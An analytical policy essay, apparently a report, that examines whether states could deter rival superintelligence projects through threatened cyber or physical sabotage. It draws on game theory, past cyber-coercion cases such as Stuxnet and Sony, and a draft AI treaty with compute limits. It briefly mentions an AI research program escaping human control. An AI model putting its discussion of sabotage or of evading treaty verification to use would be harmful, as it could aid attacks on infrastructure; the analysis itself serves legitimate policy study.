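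Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage raises a country's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other country doesn't sabotage it, and from 0 to 1 if the other does. Both therefore choose sabotage and get 1 each, when they could have had 3.

If this model is right, the threatener is certainly willing to attack. But the threat doesn't deter the target, because holding back wouldn't prevent the attack. The model supports MAIM's forecast that states will sabotage one another, but undermines the hope that threats will make sabotage unnecessary.

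Repeating such a game normally makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. With these payoffs, cooperation can last if each country values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. But RAND finds that repetition makes the AI race less stable, as does the possibility of pre-emptive strikes or of AGI producing "wonder weapons". This may be because the winner of a race might be able to prevent any later punishment, so the last rounds before AGI work like a one-round game.

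### Mild enough to use, too mild to deter

Cyber sabotage appeals to a cautious government because it is relatively mild. According to War on the Rocks, cyber operations usually destroy less than conventional attacks, so the consequences seem less serious to both the attacker and the target. This makes a state more willing to carry out its threat, but it also makes the target more willing to risk an attack.

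A state can make its threat more frightening by threatening worse damage, such as a long blackout. But the evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate comes largely from attacks that did limited damage, so the state can no longer rely on it. The target also has more reason to doubt that the state would carry out the larger attack, as with threats of punishment.

Even a small attack could cause a large conflict by accident. Lonergan makes an exception to the reassuring view for digital systems connected to nuclear forces, especially those used to command them. A government that finds an intruder in one may fear it is about to lose the ability to retaliate. AI data centres aren't part of those systems, but American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that federal agencies and infrastructure operators are starting to rely on AI for daily decisions, cybersecurity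 and emergency management. A saboteur who meant to ruin a training run might also disable an emergency service that relied on the same data centre, and the target would have to guess whether that was intentional.

An attack on a site that only trains models is less likely to hurt bystanders, so one precaution would be to keep training separate from other computing. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised AI infrastructure as one thing states could agree on to support MAIM. But a government that wanted protection from sabotage might prefer to mix training with hospitals' computing, so that an attacker would risk killing patients.

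### Would the race be dangerous anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the risk of escalation, like the problem of poor visibility, to the race to superintelligence itself. They argue that frightened states would consider attacking each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is better for them to discuss the limits in advance.

The reply is persuasive when a state is secretly willing to attack. If China would sabotage an American superintelligence project anyway, the United States is safer knowing that before starting one. But a policy of threatening sabotage also gives states reasons to place code in each other's data centres beforehand, to prepare officials for quick decisions, and to worry that their exploits will expire. Each of these makes an attack in response to a false alarm more likely. MAIM lowers the total risk only if it prevents races more dangerous than the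 crises it causes.

Mazarr thinks threats of sabotage would make things worse. Mazarr's essay repeats a warning from three RAND analysts about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity and neither knows when the critical moment has arrived.

In a chapter of her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what the technology can do and governments may miscalculate. On this view, faster development could be stabilising because it would end the uncertainty sooner, while sabotage that delayed AGI without preventing it would prolong the most dangerous period. The argument assumes that AGI's arrival would make the balance of power clearer, but a rapid advance could instead leave governments less time to work out what their rivals have.

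### The debate in Washington

Most of the literature is about China threatening the United States. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank CNAS in August 2026, considers the United States threatening China. It covers what each country might do while both pursue AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper and worked on national security in the Obama administration, argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power at a reasonable cost.

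The report recommends that the United States hold an exercise to explore when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and creating diplomatic channels with China about AI. Rehearsing an intervention is very different from threatening one, but China might find it hard to tell them apart, since an exercise can also help make a later threat believable.

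Stokes is fairly optimistic about avoiding escalation in the case of cyber sabotage. *A former Obama official is now talking about bombing Chinese data centers* (Mark, 2026) quotes the report as saying that "cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation", because states already treat cyberattacks to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. This is uncertain because, although states have come to tolerate a good deal of spying and disruption, none has had to decide whether to tolerate the loss of a project it considered vital to its survival.

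At an online event on September 3, Stokes said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. The Chinese news report *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (中华网, 2026) lists the options under discussion as diplomatic, espionage, cyber and physical measures, including preventive strikes on data centres. Stokes has also acknowledged that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China, and that the agencies would have to weigh the risk of general war.

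The headlines were less careful. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) kept the word "consider", but *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) turned an option for study into a demand. Neither the report nor the remarks were a statement of American policy, as 中华网 acknowledged while complaining that such public discussion poisons the atmosphere. The same article quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, calling it extremely reckless to attack data centres over how China might use them in future.

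The episode shows how a signal can change before it reaches the other side. If the United States threatened cyber sabotage against only one kind of training run, Chinese leaders might first hear about it through headlines about bombing.

### When data centres come under physical attack

In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones. The attacks made it harder to believe that commercial data centres are off limits in a war.

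Iran's attacks on data centres are weaker evidence about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Iran was already fighting the United States, so it didn't have to worry that hitting a data centre would start a war. It also attacked sites in third countries that served ordinary cloud customers, and there is no sign that it was trying to stop anyone from training a model. A peacetime strike on a training site in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be a much bigger escalation.

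Whether a state would carry out its threat may depend heavily on where the data centre is. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries seeking to harm their rivals may increasingly target data centres. An American site in the Gulf is closer to some of those adversaries than one in Indiana, and attacking it would not be an attack on American soil. If American companies trained frontier models abroad, a state could attack the data centres with somewhat less fear of retaliation, which would make its threat more believable.

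Data centres face physical dangers besides missiles and drones. In a survey that American Security Project cites, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024 and ahead of ransomware and other cyber threats. An insider could damage network equipment, sabotage software or prepare for a later cyberattack. Using an insider would give the threatening state some advantages of both physical and cyber attacks, since the damage can be physical while the culprit remains hard to identify. But if a foreign agent were arrested inside a data centre, the state would find that harder to explain away than a piece of malicious code.

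Supporters of MAIM propose physical strikes as a fallback if cyberattacks fail. Mazarr doubts this fallback would be much use against a superpower, because he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A strike on only the few largest training sites would be feasible, but it would carry much of the same risk of war and leave many of the rival's chips intact.

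### Restraint and resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. Each country would formally promise not to attack the other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programs, invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its society against the harm AI can do. This protection is the centre of the strategy and covers stronger cybersecurity, better-protected infrastructure, and practice at keeping essential services going when systems fail.

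Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because it calls for both sides to keep their AI projects vulnerable to a first strike and to stay ready to launch one. He would have each side protect its projects and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

The proposal relies on Mazarr's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment giving one country total superiority. Discoveries still need testing, and factories still take time to build. If the forecast is right, a government would rarely have to choose between attacking immediately and losing permanently. Mazarr concedes that a single decisive threshold could change this, and that leaders might also be tempted to attack if they believed in such a threshold, even mistakenly. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had about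 doubled in speed makes the long time frame less certain, although fast progress can still come in small steps.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) makes a similar recommendation that relies less on promises. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack survives it and can still respond, so its owner doesn't have to shoot first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient and to develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. They aim to avoid disaster however the technology develops and to keep as many options as possible open to American leaders.

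Rideout is a strategy for surviving a rival's lead, and is explicitly not meant to win the race or slow it down. Sabotage has little place in it, because if the United States can survive a rival's lead, it doesn't have to gamble on stopping a training run at the last moment. Countermeasures lower *D*, the loss from letting the rival finish, and so reduce the temptation to attack. A rival that took similar precautions would also have less reason to attack American projects.

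Resilience has a practical advantage over threats and promises, because a well-protected project is harder to sabotage whether or not a rival believes what Washington says. But protection works just as well for a reckless project as for a careful one. If China hardened its data centres and then began an automated research program that seemed likely to escape human control, the United States would have lost much of its ability to interrupt it. Weapons built to counter a rival's army might also be of little use against an AI that nobody commanded.

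## What past attempts at cyber coercion achieved

No state is publicly known to have tried to make a rival abandon a training run by hacking it. The evidence on whether that could work comes from other disputes, in which states attacked nuclear plants, power grids, government networks and a film studio. The targets rarely conceded, although the attackers often hadn't made clear demands.

### Twelve concessions in 433 incidents

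The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness maintain the best-known record, the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, which covers attacks between pairs of states with a recent history of hostility. *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) sets out the rules for including an incident. A government must have carried out or approved the attack, and the target must be a government body or an organisation important to the country, such as a power company, a defence contractor or a major news outlet. At least two sources must blame a state, and the researchers wait a year or more for the facts to settle. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, 2018) defines a concession as a change in the target's behaviour that gives the attacker a strategic advantage.

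| Years covered | Incidents | Share with a concession | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | 192 | 5.7% | 11 |
| 2000–2016 | 266 | 4.5% | 12 |
| 2000–2020 | 433 | 2.8% | 12 |

The figures in the last two rows come from the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The success rate has halved since the first version, but the number of concessions has hardly changed. The latest version added 167 incidents but apparently no concessions.

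Hacking also never won a concession by itself. A Cato Institute paper, based on an unfinished version of the dataset, counts 11 operations out of 272 that led to even a temporary concession. In all 11, the attacker also used other pressure, such as diplomacy, sanctions or military threats. Most were long American campaigns against Chinese or Russian spies.

American pressure on China in 2015 shows how hard it is to separate the effects of covert retaliation from those of negotiation. After Chinese hackers stole the personal records of more than 20 million American federal employees and contractors, the Obama administration retaliated covertly and negotiated. That September the two presidents agreed to stop stealing each other's intellectual property, and China reportedly cut back its spying sharply. The covert retaliation may have helped, but nobody outside the two governments can say how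 much. China also gave up only one kind of spying, which it could quietly resume, whereas a state that halts its leading AI project may never catch up.

Most targets seem to have put up with the attacks. About two-thirds of the 272 operations drew no cyber response within a year. This eases concerns about escalation, but a state that can ignore an attack has little reason to make concessions to end it.

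### What the count leaves out

The 2.8% figure is a poor guide to how often an explicit threat works. Newsome (2018) objects in a review titled *Cyber Strategy* that most of the attackers weren't trying to change anyone's behaviour. Espionage makes up 61% of the latest dataset, and a spy who steals the plans for a fighter jet can succeed without changing what the target does.

Only 10.7% of the incidents, or about 46, were attempts to damage or destroy something. The success rate of these attacks was at most 26%, which assumes that all 12 concessions followed them. That maximum isn't far below the 35% that Downes found for compellence in general. The same calculation for the 2000–2014 data gives a maximum of 44%. Some of the destructive attacks also came without a demand. So the dataset shows that hacking rarely brings concessions, but it doesn't show that a cyber threat with a clear demand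 works much less often than other threats.

Secrecy hides some failures and some successes. Valeriano and Maness leave out attacks that nobody noticed, arguing that a target can't be coerced by something it doesn't know about. That is reasonable for a study of coercion, but it excludes sabotage that caused a useful delay while passing for an accident. Their dataset would miss a government that quietly gave in to a private threat, since neither side would want to publicise it. It also can't include successful deterrence, because if a threat of sabotage persuades a state never to begin a training run, there is no attack to record.

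Other choices could bias the result in the opposite direction. Sanctions or military threats, rather than cyber operations, may have produced some of the 12 concessions. In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) criticise existing datasets for favouring very large attacks, which might be more likely than small ones to bring concessions. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* uses different inclusion rules and lists 3,416 incidents for 2000–2024. Adding thousands of minor intrusions to the denominator would push the success rate towards zero without adding evidence about serious threats.

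Valeriano and Maness argue that most operations come to light eventually, so the known cases are representative. That may be true of operations that cause visible damage, but it is harder to believe of private threats.

A more basic limitation of the dataset for judging MAIM is that few of its 433 incidents involved anything that either government considered essential to its survival, and none scores above six on the researchers' ten-point severity scale. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that leaders often choose cyber operations because they don't want to accept the consequences of stronger action, and that targets can infer this. Some past threats may have failed because the attacker plainly didn't care enough about the outcome. If a state feared a rival's superintelligence, both states would care much more.

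### Stuxnet and Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet is the closest parallel to sabotaging an AI project. It targeted a secretive state programme that mattered greatly to its government, and the attackers wanted to slow the programme down without starting a war.

Stuxnet was malware that altered the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while sending the operators false readings, so they saw nothing wrong. Iran was using thousands of centrifuges there, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The plant's control network had no internet connection, and the Elcano Royal Institute notes that the attackers needed an existing spy network to get the malware inside.

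Outsiders can estimate the damage because international inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges. Natanz had 8,692 installed in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and by the following February Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) points out that this model of centrifuge often broke anyway, but that so many failures in a short time were unusual. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) later reported that Iran also switched off many more centrifuges that weren't broken.

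Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. That November, inspectors reported that enrichment at Natanz had temporarily stopped, but nobody outside Iran could establish why. The head of Iran's nuclear agency, Ali Akbar Salehi, then said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. The Iranian government admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges, but it replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

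Experts still disagree about how much time Iran lost. In February 2011 Albright and his colleagues concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion during 2010 but hadn't delayed the growth of its stock of enriched uranium. They did see one lasting effect, on the number of centrifuges Iran could still build. Iran Times quotes their estimate that Iran might have had enough raw material for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. It had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakdowns, so it could build perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 more. Replacing the 1,000 that Stuxnet destroyed would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

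Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, doubts that Stuxnet achieved even this much. She finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and thinks the attack may have benefited Iran overall. According to a Cato Institute article, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

#### Was it coercion?

Miguel Alberto Gomez, in the Elcano paper, calls Stuxnet a coercive failure. That seems slightly unfair, because the attackers may never have attempted coercion. They made no demand, offered no promise to stop, and disguised the centrifuge failures as bad engineering. Until Stuxnet was discovered in June 2010, it was an attempt to set back enrichment by brute force rather than by persuading Iran to stop. After that, Iran could easily guess who was responsible and what they wanted, since the UN Security Council had been passing resolutions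 against its enrichment programme for years. If Iran's leaders took the attack as a warning, they ignored it and continued enriching uranium.

Iran did eventually negotiate, agreeing to freeze parts of its nuclear programme in November 2013 and signing a fuller agreement in 2015. Lonergan and Poznansky report that many experts credit Iran's desire for relief from sanctions, which had taken years and the cooperation of many countries to become painful. Stuxnet might have helped by giving the sanctions more time to work. But Iran came to the talks with almost ten times as much enriched uranium as it had in 2008, so the sabotage hadn't weakened its position much. Hidden sabotage is also unlikely to have made Iran pessimistic about its technology, because by 2013 Iran had known the real cause of the failures for three years.

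#### How an AI project differs

Stuxnet showed that a determined state can damage specialized equipment on an isolated network. It also suggests that the damage may matter less than the attacker hopes. Iran still had the uranium it had already enriched, much as a developer still has its saved checkpoints after a training run crashes, and the remaining centrifuges kept adding to the stockpile.

Sabotaging AI training differs from sabotaging Iran's centrifuges in several ways. Iran lost 1,000 of its 8,692 centrifuges, or roughly 12%, while a fault in far fewer chips can halt a whole training run, at least until engineers work around it. Iran was short of materials and couldn't freely buy replacements, whereas a leading AI developer can usually buy more chips, though not always a new electrical transformer. Delays also matter more in AI. A few months made little difference to a nuclear programme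 that had already taken decades, but they could decide a close race to automate AI research.

A saboteur of AI training would also know less about the results, because nobody publishes regular counts of the working GPUs in a rival's data centre. The attackers at Natanz could read inspectors' reports every three months, and even with those reports, experts were still arguing years later about what had happened.

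Attackers of an AI project might also have to spend more than its owners. The Belfer Center judges in a policy brief that sabotaging machinery by cyberattack often costs the attacker more than prevention would cost the defender. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake should be willing to pay for prevention.

Under President Obama, American hackers tried to make North Korean missile tests fail by interfering with the missiles' command and guidance systems. The Cato paper concludes that the operations avoided escalation but failed to halt the missile programme.

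### Sony gives way, for a while

The strongest case for cyber coercion is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Hackers whom the American government linked to North Korea stole and published the studio's confidential files, damaged its network and demanded that it withdraw the film. They also threatened cinemas. The big cinema chains dropped the film, and Sony cancelled the release. President Obama publicly called this a mistake, and four days later Sony announced a small cinema release. It also made the film available online.

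In *On Cyber Coercion*, Sharp (2017) counts North Korea's attack on Sony as a success. Sharp argues that cyberattacks coerce by imposing costs and destabilising the target's leadership until giving in hurts less than holding out. Sony suffered about $80 million in damage, and a top executive stepped down after the leaks. Sharp also argues that the attack reduced the film's audience. North Korea faced mostly symbolic sanctions in response.

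Valeriano, Jensen and Maness classify the same attack as a failure because, although Sony changed its plans, North Korea didn't get the outcome it wanted. Newsome disagrees, noting that other studios became warier of films that might upset governments. They disagree partly about whether a partial, temporary retreat counts as success. It would for a state trying to delay a training run, since even a few weeks' delay might be useful. It is also unclear how much the hacking contributed to the retreat, because the cinemas had to consider their customers' safety, which stolen emails don't normally endanger.

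Sharp accepts that Sony was a company and not a state, but considers this objection irrelevant for two reasons. First, most scholars think cyberspace favours strong states over weak actors, and the attack on Sony fits that view. Second, the United States may one day want to coerce someone weaker than itself, as North Korea did. Both reasons concern weaker targets, so they do little to show that a state could coerce a superpower by threatening its most important AI project.

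The earlier arithmetic shows why Sony was so much easier to coerce. Its gain from going ahead (*V*) was the profit on one film. Its expected loss from stopping while a rival continued (*A*) was close to zero, since shelving *The Interview* would not have let another studio dominate Hollywood. Compared with those stakes, $80 million and the humiliation of its leadership were large. A government that expects an AI project to decide its future has a far larger *V* and *A*, and it can compensate the company for its losses or order it to continue.

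Still, companies do most frontier training, and leaks of their managers' private emails might force out a chief executive or turn researchers against one another. That could slow the work, particularly before the government has taken much interest. But Obama's reaction suggests that once a foreign government openly gives orders to a domestic company, the company's own government has a reason to insist that it refuse.

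### Blackouts in Ukraine

Russian hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine at least twice. In December 2015 they cut power to roughly 225,000 customers for several hours, and a year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ukraine didn't change its policy towards Russia after either attack.

The blackouts belonged to a much longer campaign, mostly against civilian targets. In *Russia's Countervalue Cyber Approach*, Wilde (2024) argues that Russia hoped to wear down Ukrainians' morale and trust in their government, but instead made them more determined and brought them more Western help. Wilde compares the campaign to the bombing of cities. The political scientist Robert Pape studied more than thirty air campaigns and concluded that coercion "hardly ever succeeds by raising costs and risks to civilians", because the victims become angry and rally behind their leaders. Recent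 surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel found that cyberattacks on civilian services also caused more anger than anxiety.

Kostyuk and Zhukov examined 1,841 cyber events in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016 and found no discernible influence on the fighting.

Russia's campaign is a weak test of an explicit threat, because Russia didn't openly say which Ukrainian decision would prevent the blackouts. It is better evidence about the effects of punishment. A state that can't reliably ruin a training run might threaten the target's power grid instead, and Ukraine's experience suggests that blackouts of a few hours would produce more anger than compliance. The public might even come to see a company's AI project as a national cause. That reaction could be weaker than in Ukraine, where the country's independence was at stake, because many people would be less willing to go without power for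 a training run.

An attack on the data centre's own electricity supply would be coercion by denial, so Pape's finding about civilians wouldn't apply. But the Ukrainian blackouts suggest that this may not work well either, because the power soon came back, and a short outage barely delays a training run unless equipment breaks.

In late 2023, Russian military intelligence knocked Ukraine's largest mobile operator, Kyivstar, offline. It had spent a long time inside the company's network and apparently sacrificed that access to carry out the attack. Kyivstar was working again within days. Wilde suspects that the main benefit to the agency was being seen to do something.

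### Volt Typhoon and the threat without words

In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that they say works for the Chinese state, had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because the networks held little that a spy would want, the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denies involvement.

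American intelligence's 2023 threat assessment, which Lonergan and Poznansky quote, had already suggested a motive for Volt Typhoon. It said that if China believed war was imminent, it would consider attacking American infrastructure to deter military action, partly by causing panic. China has never publicly attached a demand to Volt Typhoon, but most American officials could guess that it might be to stay out of a war over Taiwan.

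Lonergan and Montgomery (2022) argue in *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* that having or even demonstrating a capability isn't enough without a clear demand. When China compromised some networks, American officials had to infer the demand from the intrusions, and they could equally have concluded that China was preparing for a war it had already decided to fight.

As far as the public can see, the United States responded by removing the intruders, warning infrastructure companies and planning more attacks of its own. By March 2026 the Trump administration had adopted an offence-first cyber strategy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* criticises the strategy as a dangerous miscalculation that won't reduce China's campaigns, and adds that American cyber defences have deteriorated. None of this looks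 like a concession. But the threat, if it is one, is about a war that hasn't begun. A president deciding whether to defend Taiwan might privately give some weight to the prospect of blackouts at home, and the public might never find out.

A state trying to deter AI training could likewise hack a rival's data centres in a way meant to be discovered. If the state had already declared which training runs it would attack, the rival would readily see the intrusion as a threat, just as anyone worried about Taiwan readily sees Volt Typhoon as one. Without such a declaration, the rival would probably mistake the intrusion for espionage.

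Access to a frontier AI developer's systems would be harder to keep than access to American infrastructure. That infrastructure belongs to thousands of organisations, including small water utilities with almost no security staff, so China can lose many footholds and still have others. A frontier AI developer has a few very large sites and some of the best security tools in the world, and could search all its sites within weeks of discovering the first foothold.

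### Cyber operations without the threat

None of these cases comes close to showing that a cyberattack alone could make a major power give up a project it thought vital. The most successful one briefly changed a film studio's plans. But Lonergan and Poznansky warn against judging cyber operations by a standard that other tools also fail to meet. Cyber coercion is hard partly because coercion is hard with any tool. Years of sanctions and President Trump's threat of "fire and fury" didn't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and President Obama's red line didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons.

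Lonergan and Poznansky think states should mostly use cyber operations to gather information that helps them choose other kinds of pressure. In the rare cases where cyber coercion might work, they expect it to be one part of a larger package. This fits the dataset, in which every concession came with some other form of pressure. In guidance that Lonergan and Poznansky recommend as a model, the British government acknowledges that there is little evidence offensive cyber operations can be a "primary contributor to deterrence".

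Johansmeyer (2026), in *Small and Unthreatening*, studied three notorious outbreaks of malicious software and found that the financial damage was more limited and more reversible than people had feared. Johansmeyer therefore recommends cyberattacks as a milder alternative to military force. Valeriano and Jensen, in *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, treat them as a possible way out of a crisis. However, threatening a cyberattack is less coercive if the damage would be limited and reversible.

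A state worried about a rival's AI may benefit most from access to the rival's networks if it uses that access to spy rather than to cause damage. It could identify forbidden training runs and learn which shortages are slowing the rival down. Knowing about the shortages would help it decide whether to restrict chip exports or offer a deal.

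## Sabotage as a means of enforcing an AI treaty

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty limiting how much AI each of them trains. Each will still worry that the other is cheating, and both will worry about countries that never signed. They could keep sabotage in reserve as the treaty's penalty of last resort.

The idea is older than MAIM. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international halt to frontier AI. According to MIRI's essay on MAIM, he wrote that the countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

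### Threats with and without a treaty

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes two ways states might hold AI back. In "Threat of Sabotage", which closely resembles MAIM, countries keep their AI weak even without a treaty, because they expect rivals to attack it otherwise. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries agree on limits, build the means to monitor AI chips and shut them down, and eventually stop frontier development together. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and favour a halt, rate the risk of war as high under Threat of Sabotage and low under a halt.

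A standoff needs little cooperation, but each state draws its own red line and decides for itself when a rival has crossed it. Barnett and Scher think its stability depends on how well states can see and sabotage each other's projects, and on the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to get secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. Security also has to be strong enough to keep terrorists out of AI projects but weak enough to let rival governments in, a balance that seems hard to maintain on purpose.

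States could make a standoff safer by agreeing to monitor each other or by dismantling data centres. Both have precedents. The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly reconnaissance planes over one another's territory, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required navies to scrap ships. As rivals adopt more of these measures, their standoff gradually turns into a treaty.

### From a limit to an attack

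*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed treaty design. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is one five-hundredth of the size of Grok 4's training run, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations. Members would also have to ban research into better training algorithms, and anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them at a declared site.

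An executive council governs the treaty. At first its only members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. A technical body collects declarations and coordinates inspections, but either country can veto its decisions.

| Step | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | The council | Each member bans larger runs at home |
| Routine checks | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse a run | Developers hand over training code and data for review |
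| Accusation | Any member | The accused replies within 36 hours and explains within 5 days |
| Challenge inspection | The council | The accused opens the site within 24 hours |
| Finding of breach | The council | The technical body compiles the evidence |
| Lesser penalties | The council, or members on their own | The violator accepts more monitoring or gives up chips; members impose sanctions |
| Sabotage or force | Any member with credible evidence | That member |
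| Review of the attack | The council | Members penalise an unjustified attacker |

The draft treaty sets deadlines for answering an accusation but none for stopping a forbidden training run once a state is found in breach. The council would have to add a deadline that falls before the run ends.

A member that wants to attack doesn't need the council's permission. It is supposed to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A government that fears a rival's superintelligence will probably consider this an emergency. When it attacks, or as soon as security allows, the member must state publicly what it has targeted, why, and what would make it stop.

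The larger difficulty is that the council must act by consensus. If China accuses the United States, the United States can block the inspection, the finding and the penalties. If China then attacks, it can block a finding that the attack was unjustified. So between the two countries that matter most, the formal procedure works only if the accused cooperates. Otherwise, an accusation leads straight to unilateral action. Scher and colleagues partly accept this, and have each country run its own verification effort because they expect neither to rely on anyone else's.

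### How much warning a low limit gives

A low limit gives other countries more time to respond, because a violator crosses it long before it has trained anything new. With each chip again sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to cross the treaty's limit | Time to match Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |
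| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks |

If a violator uses 100,000 chips and inspectors notice at once, the accusation and inspection take six days, leaving more than four months for penalties. If the violator uses a million chips, about eight days are left for penalties.

Better algorithms would shrink these margins. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run within the legal limit would match Grok 4 in less than six years. As dangerous AI needs fewer chips, more people can build it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that verification could become much harder if developers learn to spread training across distant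 sites.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions may be the hardest part to enforce. For this, the draft relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside risky organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers might be quite effective against a large project. If a secret project employs 200 researchers, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 87%, compared with 18% for a project with 20 researchers.

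The draft dates from November 2025, and AI progress may already have made part of it out of date. Scher and colleagues warned that once a trained model can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. To enforce controls on running models, inspectors would have to look at what the chips are doing all day, even at sites where no training happens.

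### What a treaty improves

A treaty replaces a disputed red line with a numerical limit on training. Under the draft, the parties agree to presume that a developer who trains above the limit without permission wanted superintelligence, so the technical body doesn't have to prove it. The limit could still be wrong, because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set it low for that reason.

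Shared evidence reduces false alarms. In the earlier example with 20 Chinese projects, American intelligence flagged an average of 0.8 forbidden runs and 1.9 innocent projects, so 70% of its alarms were false. Suppose inspectors visit every flagged site, recognise 95% of forbidden runs and wrongly condemn 5% of innocent projects. On average, they would identify 0.76 forbidden runs and wrongly condemn about 0.1 innocent projects, so 11% of their findings would be false. Inspections are less useful for finding forbidden runs that intelligence misses. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so if a secret cluster could be at any of 200 suspicious sites, random visits would have a 10% chance of finding it each year.

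Legitimacy mainly affects how other governments respond to sabotage. If the targeted state had promised not to build the project, they have more reason to join sanctions against it and less reason to sympathise with it. The draft treaty also commits its members not to retaliate against measured attacks that follow its rules. A government that has just lost its leading AI project might break that promise, but it would have to explain why.

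A treaty's greatest advantage over one-sided threats is probably that both sides stop. A country that complies with a one-sided threat fears that its rival will get ahead, whereas a treaty binds the rival too and lets inspectors check. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty might then need very little force. If political leaders understand how dangerous a race is, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and the prospect of restarting the race may be enough to enforce the treaty.

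Suppose each country's payoff is 3 if both comply with the treaty, 1 if both cheat, 2 if it cheats while the other complies, and 0 if it complies while the other cheats. Each then does better by complying if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to comply. In this case, inspections that build confidence in the other's compliance help more than threats. But this assumes that a country gains less by cheating while the other complies than it does when both comply. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance would raise the payoff for cheating while the other complies from 2 to 4, and would cheat whatever it believed about its rival.

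### What a treaty leaves unsolved

A treaty gives the violator no evidence that anyone can sabotage its training run. Members still have to keep their exploits secret, and each exploit may stop working before they need it. The public statement fixes one weakness of covert sabotage, since the violator learns who attacked and how to end the attacks. But the violator's engineers also learn that they should look for an intruder.

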